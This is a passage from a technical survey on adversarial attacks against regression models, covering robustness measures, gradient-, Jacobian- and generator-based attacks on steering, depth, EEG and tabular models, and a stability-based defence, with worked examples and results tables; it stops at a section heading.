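The simplest measure is the largest change in output within the perturbation budget:

$$D(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} |f(x+\delta) - f(x)|$$

This needs no target, so a tester can compute it for any input. A second measure fixes the change in output and looks for the smallest perturbation that achieves it:

$$\rho_t(x) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad |f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \ge t$$

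The threshold t replaces the classifier's boundary. The output can move by t within the budget ε exactly when ρₜ(x) is at most ε, so the two measures contain the same information if a tester computes them for every budget and threshold.

The third measure is the largest residual, which compares the attacked prediction with the original target:

$$R(x) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} |y - f(x+\delta)|$$

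The attack that changes a prediction most can differ from the one that produces the largest residual. Suppose a network predicts 12 metres for a wall at 10 metres, and an attacker can move the prediction down to 9 or up to 14. Moving it to 9 is the larger change, but it reduces the error from 2 metres to 1. Moving it to 14 increases the error to 4 metres.

For small budgets, a network is often close to linear, so a perturbation and its opposite move the output by about the same amount in opposite directions. Gupta and colleagues use this in their attack, trying both directions and keeping the one that takes the prediction further from the target. The error should therefore grow by about as much as the output moves, and their averages for four datasets fit this closely:

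| Dataset | Error before | Change in output | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0.0064 | 0.0040 | 0.0103 |
| Red wine quality | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Abalone age | 1.68 | 0.36 | 2.04 |
| Flight times | 0.0092 | 0.0118 | 0.0209 |

They also report a relative increase in error, averaged only over the examples whose error rose. On the power plant data, random Gaussian noise scored 0.33 on this measure, about half the attack's 0.62, although it raised the average error only from 0.0064 to 0.0065. The noise made some predictions better and others worse, and the measure left out the improvements.

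Comparing an attack with random noise separates the attack's effect from ordinary sensitivity to disturbance. Huang, Martin and colleagues made this comparison for models that estimate the properties of stars from their spectra. On their measure of sensitivity, a Bayesian neural network scored 6.93, almost the same as a linear regression at 6.92. A quadratic model that instead predicts a star's spectrum from its properties was more robust, at 4.50.

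### Choosing a threshold

Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, count an input as adversarial if it changes a predicted steering angle by at least a set threshold. The right threshold depends on the application. In a depth map, the same error matters more for near objects than for distant ones, so a single threshold would not suit every pixel. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) reports success rates at several thresholds, so readers can apply their own.

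Relative thresholds can exaggerate small changes when the original output is near zero. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) gives an example in which an attack changes a steering angle from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees, a difference of about 47%. The same 2-degree change would be 400% if the original angle were −0.5, though it might affect the car's path no more than before.

The same study also divides scaled steering angles into left, straight and right, with a cut-off of 0.15. This restores a boundary but ignores the size of the change. Moving the angle from 0.14 to 0.16 counts as a successful attack, while a change 14 times larger, from −0.14 to 0.14, does not.

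An attacker may also want the model to predict a particular value. In the point attack of Arce and colleagues, the attacker chooses a target G* and searches within the perturbation budget for the input that brings the prediction closest to it. Success is measured by the remaining distance between the prediction and G*, so an attack that moves the output too far fails.

### The local Lipschitz constant

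The local Lipschitz constant describes how steeply the output can change around x. Within the budget, it is the largest ratio of output change to perturbation size:

$$K(x) = \max_{0 < \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{|f(x+\delta) - f(x)|}{\|\delta\|}$$

A Lipschitz constant K that holds within the perturbation budget ε limits all three measures. The output can move by at most Kε, so the largest residual is at most the original error plus Kε. A perturbation within the budget must have a size of at least t/K to move the output by t.

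The linear model 2.1a − b, with inputs a and b, has a Lipschitz constant of 3.1 under the L-infinity norm, which is the sum of its absolute weights. With a budget of 0.1, the output can move by up to 0.31, and moving it by 1 would take a perturbation of about 0.32. A linear model reaches these limits exactly, but a nonlinear one may not. If the output rises by 1 metre over the first 0.01 of the perturbation and then levels off, the Lipschitz constant is 100. The limit for a budget of 0.1 is then 10 metres, although the output never moves by more than 1 metre.

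For models with several outputs, Balda and colleagues use the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. To a first approximation, a perturbation of size ε can change the output by at most ε times the Jacobian's operator norm, which is the most the Jacobian can stretch a perturbation of size 1.

A small Lipschitz constant makes a model hard to attack but not necessarily accurate. Nguyen and Raff observe that a model with a constant output is useless, even though an attacker cannot change its predictions. They add that forcing a model to be flatter than the true relationship makes it underfit. Robustness therefore has to be judged against how fast the correct output changes with the input.

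### A worked example

Let f*(x) be the correct output at x, without measurement noise. Suppose f*(a, b) = 2a − b and the model predicts 2.1a − b. At the input (1, 1), the correct output is 1 and the model predicts 1.1, so the error is 0.1.

The attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. To raise the prediction as much as possible, they increase a and decrease b, which gives (1.1, 0.9). The model then predicts 2.31 − 0.9 = 1.41, so the error relative to the original target of 1 rises from 0.10 to 0.41.

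But the correct output has also changed. At the new input it is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, so the true error is only 0.11. The prediction moved by 0.31, and 0.30 of that matched the change in the correct output. The true error therefore rose by only 0.01, although the error measured against the original label quadrupled.

The same budget has very different effects on other models:

| Model | Error at (1, 1) | Largest original-label error | Largest true error |
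|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − b (correct) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2.1a − b | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 1.9a − b | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Always 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Judged by original-label error, the model that always outputs 1 is perfectly robust and the correct model is not. True error reverses that ranking.

An attack on the third model can even improve its prediction. The attacker maximises the original-label error by moving the input to (0.9, 1.1), where the model predicts 0.61 and the correct output is 0.70. This raises the original-label error from 0.10 to 0.39 but lowers the true error to 0.09. The attacker also misses the inputs with the largest true error, those with a = 1.1.

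A tester who knows how fast the correct output can change can still learn something from the original-label error. If K* is the local Lipschitz constant of f* and the original target has no noise, then

$$|f^*(x') - f(x')| \ \ge\ |y - f(x')| - K^*\varepsilon$$

In the example, K* is 3, so an error of 0.41 against the original label proves a true error of at least 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11. An error below 0.30 against the original label would not prove that there is any true error. A noisy target requires subtracting the size of the noise as well.

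### The same problem in classification and in theory

Classification has the same ambiguity, but it matters less often. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) found three definitions in use, which compare the prediction at the perturbed input with the original prediction, the original correct label, or the correct label of the perturbed input. All three coincide if the original prediction was correct and small perturbations never change the correct label. Many image tasks meet the second condition, because a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. In regression, f* usually changes at least a little whenever a relevant input does.

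Diochnos and colleagues recommend the third definition, which corresponds to true error, and note that all three extend to other losses. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), however, rejects the third definition because testers usually have no labels for perturbed inputs. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) instead excludes any perturbation that changes the label given by a reference classifier. A strict version of that rule would exclude nearly every perturbation in regression, so the tester has to estimate how far the correct output moved.

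Much of the theory uses the original-label definition. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, describe the following measure as widely adopted, where r is the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|X'-X\| \le r}\big[f(X') - f^*(X)\big]^2$$

The model predicts from the perturbed input X′, but its error is measured against the correct output for the original input X. In the worked example, even a model that had learned 2a − b perfectly would have a squared error of 0.30² = 0.09. According to *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks* (2024), the best achievable worst-case error has two terms. The first shrinks with more data at the same rate as it would without an attacker. The second depends on how much the true function can change within the attack budget, and more data does not reduce it.

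Part of an original-label error can still come from a real fault in the model. Peng and Yang show that models which fit their training targets exactly do worse under attack than the best possible method, even though they can be optimal without an attacker. An exact fit reproduces the noise in each training target, so an attacker can move the input to the nearby training example with the largest noise. If the noise is Gaussian, the median size of the largest noise is 0.67 standard deviations with one example in reach and about 2.7 with 100. More data can therefore make these models easier to attack. The resulting error is true error because the noise was never part of the correct output.

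### When the original target still applies

Keeping the original target is defensible when the perturbation cannot change the quantity the model predicts. *Fooling Computer Vision into Inferring the Wrong Body Mass Index* describes attacks on a network that estimates body mass index from a photograph of a face. Editing the pixels does not change the person's weight or height. Similarly, adding imperceptible noise to a depth network's input photograph does not change the distances in the scene, so the error attacks on depth networks described earlier measure a real loss of accuracy.

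The perturbation can be visible. Machiraju and Balasubramanian add generated fog to driving scenes and require only that a person would give the same answer with and without it. Their fog changed the predicted steering angle by nearly 1 radian on average, or roughly 60 degrees, though the road still bent the same way. Fog wouldn't count as adversarial for a network that estimates visibility, because it would change the correct answer.

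One task that Balda and colleagues attack is autoencoding, in which a network is trained to reproduce its input. Even tiny image noise therefore changes the correct output. A perfect autoencoder would reproduce the noise too, so its error against the original label, the clean image, would equal the size of the perturbation.

Changes to tabular inputs are harder to justify, because each feature is often a cause of the target or closely related to it. Nguyen and Raff allow changes of up to 0.1 in every normalised feature. In one of their datasets, the target is the number of murders in a community, and the features include income per person and the police budget. Changing those could well change the correct prediction. They acknowledge in a footnote that the original target is not strictly right for the perturbed input, but they keep it because they do not know the function that generated the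 data.

Gupta and colleagues face the same problem with flight times, where the inputs include speed and distance. A flight of 1,600 kilometres takes 2 hours at 800 kilometres per hour and about 1 hour 54 minutes at 840. If an attacker raises the speed from 800 to 840 and the model correctly predicts the shorter time, its error against the original label is still about 6 minutes. Gupta and colleagues scale the perturbation budget by the spread of the inputs and suggest not perturbing unordered categories such as the airline. This makes the perturbations more realistic, but the reported errors may still include correct responses to the changed inputs.

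The original target is still correct if the attacker falsifies a measurement without changing the physical system. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* assumes that an intruder corrupts sensor readings before they reach a model of a nuclear cooling system. The original-label error then measures the harm to an operator who relies on the prediction. It does not show that the model is at fault, because a model that gave the right answer for every possible reading would also be wrong about the reactor when its readings were false.

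### Accounting for the change in the correct output

Nguyen and Raff estimate how much the output may reasonably change by taking the difference between each training example's target and that of its nearest neighbour. During training, they penalise the model only if its output changes by more than this difference within a radius set by the distance to the neighbour. If two similar houses sold for 300,000 and 320,000 dollars, the model's output may vary by up to 20,000 dollars within that radius without penalty. The estimate is crude because two houses can sell for the same price by coincidence, which would reduce the permitted change to zero.

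In a theoretical study, the true function is known, so the attacker can be restricted to perturbations that leave its output unchanged. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, do this for linear regression by allowing only perturbations at right angles to the true weights. In the worked example, one such perturbation leads to (1.05, 1.1), where the correct output is still 1 and the prediction rises from 1.1 to 1.105. The original-label error and the true error are therefore equal, but the restriction excludes the inputs where the true error reaches 0.11. With this definition, they found that ridge regularisation, which penalises large weights, can reduce the error under attack even when the training targets contain no noise.

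A simulator can supply the correct output directly. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) attacks networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. A numerical solver recalculates the solution for each perturbed input, so the attack can maximise the true error. This requires a trusted solver and enough computing power to run it repeatedly. No such solver exists for a photograph of a real room, but a tester who moves a chair can scan the room again to get the correct output.

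## Methods for generating adversarial inputs against regression models

Measuring how far an attacker can move a prediction requires finding the perturbation that moves it furthest. For a linear model, a formula gives this perturbation. For a deep network, practical methods either treat the network as linear near the input or search step by step, and both can miss the worst perturbation within the size limit. If an attack produces only a small error, the model may be robust, or the attack may have missed a worse perturbation.

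### The vanishing gradient of squared error

FGSM and PGD both follow the gradient of a loss, and squared error is the obvious choice for regression. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x \big(f(x)-y\big)^2 = 2\,\big(f(x)-y\big)\,\nabla f(x)$$

The gradient of the squared error is proportional to the residual, so neither attack can move from a point where the prediction is exactly right. The tester then records the model as perfectly robust, even if its output changes steeply nearby.

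Balda and colleagues met this problem on every image when they attacked a network that colours greyscale photographs. They used the network's own output as the target, because an attacker usually doesn't know the correct colours, and this made the residual zero. They addressed the problem with a random start, as in PGD.

A small residual can lead a gradient attack to push the prediction in the less damaging direction. Suppose a network predicts 10.1 metres for a wall at 10 metres, and the perturbation budget allows an attacker to raise the prediction to 10.6 or lower it to 7. Because the prediction is already too high, following the gradient of the squared error raises it further. The attack ends with an error of 0.6 metres and misses the possible error of 3 metres. A random start might happen to put the prediction below 10 metres, from which the attack would lower it further.

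It is safer to run the attack twice, once with f(x) as the loss and once with −f(x), and keep the result with the larger error. The gradients of these losses, ∇f(x) and −∇f(x), do not depend on the residual. Running the attack twice doubles the computation, but for a single output it covers errors in both directions.

### The best small perturbation for one output

Write g for the gradient ∇f(x). For a small perturbation δ,

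$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + g^\top\delta = f(x) + \sum_i g_i\delta_i$$

To raise the output as much as possible, the attacker maximises the sum. Under an L-infinity budget, each δᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε, so each term is at most ε|gᵢ|. Every term reaches its maximum when

$$\delta = \varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(g), \qquad \text{change} = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$$

This is the FGSM step with f itself as the loss. Under an L2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum to the length of g times the length of δ. The two are equal when δ points along g, so

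$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{change} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. The attacker then does best by spending all of it on the input with the largest gradient. For g = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the three solutions are:

| Norm | Best perturbation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| L2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
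| L1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

If a perturbation raises a linear model's output, reversing its signs lowers the output by the same amount. Haldar and Song (2023) confirm in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* that for linear regression with squared error, the best L-infinity attack is ε times the sign of the loss gradient. Their formula includes the sign of the residual, so it gives no perturbation when the fit is exact, even though raising or lowering the output would then increase the loss equally.

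The linear estimate can be inaccurate when the function is curved. If the gradient changes by at most M per unit of distance, the estimate is off by at most Mε²/2 under an L2 budget. With M = 20 in the example, the true change lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Halving the budget halves the estimated change but quarters the error bound. PGD therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

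### Several outputs and the Jacobian

A depth map has one output per pixel, and these outputs can move in many directions at once. The Jacobian J, with one row per output and one column per input, replaces the gradient, and a small perturbation changes the outputs by about Jδ. If r is the vector f(x) − y, the increase in total squared error is approximately

$$2\,r^\top J\delta + \|J\delta\|_2^2$$

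Balda and colleagues assume that the prediction is nearly right, so they drop the first term and maximise the length of Jδ. The linear method keeps only the first term, so it fails when the prediction is exactly right, even though the second term is still informative in that case.

For an L2 budget, the solution comes from the matrix JᵀJ. This matrix is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, each of length 1, with eigenvalues σ₁² ≥ σ₂² ≥ … ≥ 0. Any perturbation is a combination δ = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, and

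$$\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \delta^\top J^\top J\,\delta = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 c_i^2 \le \sigma_1^2\sum_i c_i^2 \le \sigma_1^2\varepsilon^2$$

The bound holds exactly when the whole budget goes to v₁, the top right singular vector of J. The best perturbation is therefore ±εv₁, and the outputs move by a distance of εσ₁. For example, take

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

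The eigenvalues are 8 and 2, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). With ε = 0.1, the best perturbation is about (0.071, 0.071), which changes the outputs by (0.283, 0). Increasing the first input alone by 0.1 would change them by (0.2, −0.1), a distance of only 0.224.

Storing J is impossible for large images. Balda and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder for colour images of 680 by 480 pixels, which has nearly a million inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian would hold roughly a trillion numbers. Power iteration needs only products of the form JᵀJv, which automatic differentiation can compute without storing J. It starts with a random vector v, computes JᵀJv, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. In the 2×2 example, each repetition shrinks the unwanted part of v by a factor of four relative to the part along v₁.

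### MaxCut and attacks on a group of inputs

An L-infinity budget makes the problem with several outputs much harder. The squared length of Jδ is a convex function, so its maximum over a box lies at a corner, where every input changes by exactly +ε or −ε. Write sᵢ for the sign of the change to input i and Jᵢ for column i of the Jacobian. The attacker then has to maximise

$$\varepsilon^2\sum_i\sum_j s_i s_j\, J_i^\top J_j$$

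Two columns contribute most as a pair when their inputs change in the same direction if the columns' inner product is positive, and in opposite directions if it is negative. Some sets of columns can't satisfy this for every pair. For example, if three columns all have negative inner products with each other, every pair of inputs would need opposite signs, but at least two of the three changes must have the same sign.

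This is an instance of MaxCut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that the connections between the groups have the largest total weight. Here the points are inputs, the groups are the inputs to increase and the inputs to decrease, and the weight between two inputs is minus the inner product of their columns. No known method solves MaxCut efficiently in general. With a single output the problem is easy, because changing each input in the direction of its gradient's sign maximizes the contribution of every pair at once.

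The same problem arises in what Balda and colleagues call a single-subset attack, where the attacker may alter only one group of inputs, such as one pixel. A colour pixel has three values and therefore eight sign patterns, of which four are mirror images of the others, so trying them all is easy. A group of 100 inputs has about 6 × 10²⁹ patterns even after discarding the mirror images. For larger groups, Balda and colleagues use a quick approximation:

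1. Sort the group's columns from longest to shortest.
2. Give the first a positive sign.
3. Give each later column the sign that makes it point more along the sum of the columns so far than against it.
4. Repeat for every group and keep the one with the largest estimated change.

This procedure is not guaranteed to find the best signs. The alternative is to use the gradient of the squared error at a random nearby point. The best signs are then those of the gradient, and the best group is the one with the largest sum of absolute gradients. This solution is exact for the linear approximation, but it ignores the second term in the squared error.

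Balda and colleagues tested these attacks on 20 images per dataset. An autoencoder for handwritten digits removed random noise but not the adversarial noise from the Jacobian method. Another autoencoder, for small colour photographs, withstood changes to a single pixel. Changing 100 of an image's 1,024 pixels did clearly more damage when the changes were adversarial than when they were random.

The colouring network was much more fragile. Recomputing the linear approximation over 20 steps reduced its output quality by more than 10 decibels, which means the mean squared error rose at least tenfold. The single-step Jacobian method was competitive on the digits, but it does not extend easily to several steps. After the first step, the output no longer equals the target, so the term the method drops is no longer zero.

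### The Jacobian attack on tabular data

Gupta and colleagues adapted the Jacobian approach to tabular data, where inputs have different units. They scaled the perturbation budget by the spread of each input, computed the Jacobian, and found the perturbation using the closed-form solution for the chosen input and output norms. They then ran the network with this perturbation, its opposite and any tied solutions to choose among them.

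Refining the result with projected gradient steps brought only a marginal improvement. The networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive ones unchanged, so each network is exactly linear within each region of the input space. Doubling the budget roughly doubled the change in output on all four datasets, for example from 0.36 to 0.72 for the age of abalone. The linear estimate therefore seems adequate for these small networks and budgets, but it may not suit a deep image network.

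The advantage over random noise depended on the norm. These are the average changes in the flight-time prediction with a budget of 0.1:

| Norm | Attack | Most effective random noise |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.0095 | 0.0008 |
| L2 | 0.0118 | 0.0027 |
| L-infinity | 0.0220 | 0.0099 |

Under an L-infinity limit, random noise was strongest when it moved every input up or down at random by the full budget. With few inputs, such noise often moves the most important ones in the direction the attack needs by chance. In an image with a million values, the effects of random changes almost entirely cancel out. Comparing an attack with noise on a table with few columns is therefore a poor guide to how the two will compare on images.

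An engineer may want to attack only some inputs, either to find the sensitive ones or to leave out categorical ones such as the airline. Computing the attack for only the chosen inputs uses the whole budget, whereas computing the full attack and setting the forbidden changes to zero leaves some of it unused. For a gradient of (3, 4) and an L2 budget of 1, the full attack is (0.6, 0.8). Setting the second change to zero leaves (0.6, 0), which moves the output by 1.8, while solving for the first input alone gives (1, 0), which moves it by 3.

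Gupta and colleagues solved the restricted problem directly. Excluding the categorical inputs hardly changed the results for abalone and flight times, so the continuous inputs account for nearly all of the measured vulnerability. In the wine data, attacking eight of the eleven inputs moved the output slightly more than attacking all of them (0.13 against 0.12). An exact attack could not do better with fewer inputs to change, so this small difference probably comes from the approximations.

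They also retrained the networks with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch a perturbation. A four-layer network's overall Lipschitz constant stays at or below 16, for example, if each layer stretches by at most a factor of 2. The average change under attack fell from 0.12 to 0.017 for wine and from 0.36 to 0.11 for abalone, but only from 0.0040 to 0.0039 for the power plant. These figures don't measure how much accuracy the networks lost to the constraint.

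### Raising a prediction by a set amount

Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, attacked models that read brain signals. One model estimated how drowsy a driver was, and the other estimated a person's reaction time. The attacker wanted to raise the prediction by at least a chosen amount t, using this loss:

$$\ell(x') = \max\big\{f(x) + t - f(x'),\; 0\big\}$$

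The loss starts at t, falls as the prediction rises, and reaches zero when the attack succeeds. Until then, its gradient is −∇f(x′), so it does not vanish when the model's fit is exact. To lower the prediction instead, the attacker swaps the two predictions in the formula.

The first of their two methods, CW-R, adapts an attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for classifiers. It looks for the smallest perturbation that succeeds:

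1. Minimise the L2 length of the perturbation plus c times the loss.
2. If the attack succeeds, reduce c to favour a smaller perturbation, and if it fails, increase c.
3. Repeat this search for c nine times and keep the smallest successful perturbation.

The second, IFGSM-R, is PGD that starts from the original input and uses this loss with an L-infinity budget. It ran for up to 25 steps of size 0.001, with budgets between 0.001 and 0.03.

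Meng and colleagues used data from 15 drivers and 17 people in the reaction-time study. They attacked a ridge regression and a small neural network for each task, with t = 0.2. Both methods succeeded on about 99% of the inputs or more. Random noise of similar size never succeeded. These are the results for the neural network that estimated drowsiness, trained and tested on the same driver:

| Method | Mean prediction | Root-mean-square error | Mean L2 perturbation |
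|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.372 | 0.136 | 0 |
| CW-R | 0.572 | 0.237 | 0.59 |
| IFGSM-R | 0.617 | 0.279 | 1.73 |
| Random noise | 0.372 | 0.136 | 1.87 |

CW-R raised the mean by almost exactly 0.2, whereas IFGSM-R overshot and needed a perturbation about three times as large. However, CW-R took much more computation.

The attack raised every prediction, including those that were already too low, so it made some of them more accurate. If each error had grown by 0.2, the root-mean-square error would have been around 0.32. A shift of 0.2 that is unrelated to the residuals should give an error of about 0.24, close to the result for CW-R. A success rate near 100% therefore does not mean that nearly every prediction became worse.

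Meng and colleagues also found that perturbations computed on the ridge regression worked on the neural network, and vice versa. An attacker could therefore train a substitute model and use its gradients. But the two models shared a task and data, which makes transfer easier.

### Steering angles and a penalty on size

*Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* turned the same Carlini and Wagner attack against a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. The attack minimises

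$$\|\delta\|_2 - c\,\big(f(x+\delta)-y\big)^2$$

The attack sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. A larger c puts more weight on the error and allows a larger perturbation. The experimenters chose c = 100 after a search and attacked 100 images from a driving dataset.

With squared error, the vanishing gradient returns in a slightly different form. Suppose the search starts at the original image, with a residual r and a gradient g. A tiny change of length s adds s to the objective and can subtract at most about 2c|r|‖g‖s, so it lowers the objective only if 2c|r|‖g‖ is greater than 1. With c = 100, the search would not alter an image whose residual is small compared with 0.005/‖g‖, even if a larger step could move the prediction a long way.

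The attack multiplied the squared error by a median factor of 2.43. For one image in ten, the factor exceeded 20, and the highest was 69. Nine in ten perturbations had an L2 norm below 0.57. Spread evenly over an image of 128 by 128 pixels, a perturbation of that size would change each colour value by less than one of its 255 brightness steps.

The ratio makes the damage look larger than it was. An error that grows from 0.1 to 0.83 degrees also gives a ratio of 69, because the ratio compares squared errors. The largest squared error across the images rose from 0.002 to 0.014. The dataset divides angles by 25, so these values correspond to errors of about 1.1 and 3.0 degrees. Whether a 3-degree error matters depends on the car's speed and how long the error lasts, which a test on single images cannot measure.

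### Attacks produced by a trained network

The attacks so far solve a new optimisation problem for each input. Another approach trains a second network to produce the perturbation. Haldar and Song define such an attack as a function λ that takes an input and its target and returns a perturbation within the budget. Training maximises the average loss over the data:

$$\max_\lambda\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\lambda(x,y)),\,y\big)\Big] \quad\text{with}\quad \|\lambda(x,y)\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

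Once trained, the attack network needs no further gradients from the model. Haldar and Song prove that, for sufficiently smooth models, a neural network can approximate the best attack as closely as desired. However, training may fail to find such a network.

In the fog attack of 2020, Machiraju and Balasubramanian used a trained generator to change the whole scene. They started with CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. One collection held about 3,700 sunny driving images and the other about 3,700 photographs taken in fog around Zurich. CycleGAN trains one generator to add fog and another to remove it, and requires that adding and then removing fog restores the original. Machiraju and Balasubramanian added a term for the steering network N:

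$$L = 0.8\,L_{\text{CycleGAN}} + 0.2\,\big(\theta - |N(\phi(x)) - N(x)|\big)$$

Here φ is the generator that adds fog, and θ is the desired minimum deviation, set to 0.5 radians. Like the losses ±f(x), the extra term does not depend on the target, so it can be computed without knowing the correct steering angle.

In the formula as written, θ is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. The term keeps rewarding larger deviations after the minimum is reached, unlike the loss of Meng and colleagues, which stops at zero. Machiraju and Balasubramanian observed that with θ = 0 the term became strongly negative and the pictures deteriorated. They report better pictures with θ = 0.5, but this improvement does not follow from the formula.

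The adversarial fog attack targeted two steering networks, AutoPilot and Comma AI. Their predicted angles under adversarial fog differed from those under fog from a generator trained without the extra term by an average of 1.09 radians for AutoPilot and 0.76 for Comma AI. The extra term therefore had a large effect beyond that of ordinary generated fog.

Ten people judged the pictures, and in about 48% of their answers they accepted the fog as real enough. They were asked about realism but not about which way they would steer. The claim that the original steering angle still applies is plausible for light fog, but the experiment did not test it for pictures in which the generator hid or distorted the road.

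Training on the generated fog reduced the average deviation from 1.81 to 0.17 radians for AutoPilot and from 1.88 to 0.20 for Comma AI. The test used the same kind of fog as the training. A stricter test would train a new generator against the retrained networks, because an attacker would adapt to them.

### Wireless signals, time series and attacks without gradients

*Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks* (Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov, 2025) applies a familiar attack, FGSM, to a new kind of data. The target is a linear regression that predicts path loss, the weakening of a radio signal between a base station and a user. The data are 105,842 records from a simulated 5G network in the centre of Boston, with inputs such as distance, arrival time and received power.

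The attack raised the mean squared error from 38.51 to 51.40 and lowered the share of variance explained from 0.80 to 0.72. The root-mean-square error rose from about 6.2 to 7.2 decibels. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so FGSM adds the same amount to the size of every error. If the residuals are roughly Gaussian, that amount is about 1.2 decibels.

Legashev and colleagues print the budget as 1⁻¹⁰, presumably meaning 10⁻¹⁰. If the inputs were in their original units, this number is hard to interpret, because a change of 10⁻¹⁰ metres in distance is negligible but a change of 10⁻¹⁰ watts could be a large share of a weak received signal. Scaling the budget by the spread of each input, as Gupta and colleagues do, would avoid this problem.

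They also trained classifiers to detect the altered records. The best one, LightGBM, scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. After they removed the records it flagged, the mean squared error was 37.55, about the same as before the attack. However, the detector was trained on examples of the same attack, and an attacker who knew about the detector could include its output in the attack's loss. Removing a record also leaves that user without a prediction.

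Mode and Hoque (2020), cited by Legashev and colleagues, found that regression models for forecasting multivariate time series are also vulnerable to attack. An intruder can often falsify several sensor readings at once, as in the 2026 study of neural operators for a nuclear cooling system described earlier.

Attackers of depth networks now alter the scene itself. The projector attack by Kusakabe and colleagues (2025) needs only the network's predictions. Without access to gradients, an attacker can estimate one by changing each input value slightly and rerunning the model, but this would take almost a million runs for an image of 1024 by 320 pixels. Searching over a few settings of a light pattern takes far fewer. However, this search covers only a small part of the possible perturbations, so its failure is weaker evidence of robustness than the failure of a gradient attack.

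### A defence based on numerical stability

Nguyen and Raff see adversarial inputs as a symptom of numerical instability, meaning that a small change in the input causes an unreasonably large change in the output. Their defence, Adversarial Numerical Stability Regularization (ANSR), adds a training penalty that applies only when the output changes by more than a threshold, the difference between an example's target and that of its nearest neighbour. To estimate the penalty for each training input, ANSR draws 100 random perturbations no larger than β times the distance to the neighbour. It then averages the squares of the output changes, counting changes within the threshold as zero.

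Write y⁽¹⁾ for the neighbour's target and d for the change f(x) − f(x + Δ). The loss for one example is

$$\big(y-f(x)\big)^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\Delta\Big[d^2\,\mathbf{1}\big\{|d| > |y-y^{(1)}|\big\}\Big]$$

In the earlier example of two houses whose prices differ by 20,000 dollars, a 21,000-dollar change in the prediction counts in full, including the part below the threshold.

Nguyen and Raff compared ANSR with gradient regularisation, which penalises any steep gradient, and with the pseudo-Huber loss, which gives outliers less influence than squared error does. They trained networks with one hidden layer on six regression tasks and attacked every feature with a budget of 0.1. PGD took ten steps of 0.025. These are the mean squared errors, averaged over six training runs:

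| Target | No defence, no attack | ANSR, no attack | No defence, PGD | ANSR, PGD | Gradient regularisation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price | 14.7 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 25.0 | 37.3 |
| Number of murders | 1,840 | 252 | 2,010 | 287 | 1,910 |
| Position of a CT slice | 94 | 145 | 522 | 321 | 376 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.322 | 0.251 | 0.157 |
| Compressor decay | 0.00034 | 0.00031 | 0.0173 | 0.0118 | 0.0142 |
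| Turbine decay | 0.00014 | 0.00016 | 0.0132 | 0.0127 | 0.0133 |

ANSR had the lowest error under PGD on five of the six tasks, and beat the pseudo-Huber loss on all six. The house-price result is the most convincing, because the error under attack fell by half while accuracy on clean inputs barely fell. On the CT data, the defence increased the error on clean inputs by more than half. For turbine decay, the difference under attack is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

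The sevenfold improvement for murders came mainly from ANSR making the network fit better. The undefended network was already very inaccurate on unaltered inputs, and PGD added only 170 to its error. With ANSR, PGD added 35. The pseudo-Huber loss brought a similar improvement, with an error of 354 under PGD, which suggests that outliers caused much of the undefended network's error.

The malware result raises doubts about the PGD attack. With gradient regularisation, the error was 0.169 under FGSM but only 0.157 under PGD. Both attacks had the same budget, so PGD could have used the perturbations that FGSM found. PGD therefore missed the worst case for at least some inputs, and the defended network is less robust than the error of 0.157 suggests.

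Random sampling limits ANSR too. For a linear model with 384 equally weighted features, the number in the CT data, the squared change in output from the worst L-infinity perturbation is 1,152 times the average over random perturbations in the same box. The penalty still discourages large weights, but it can miss a narrow direction in which the output changes sharply. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that their samples may not cover the region where adversarial inputs lie.

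Examples with larger target values often had larger errors under attack, but not consistently across the datasets. Examples far from their neighbours were no more vulnerable than others, and in the compressor and turbine data the most successful attacks were in densely populated regions. A tester therefore can't concentrate on isolated examples and assume that the rest are safe.

### Access, limits and goals compared

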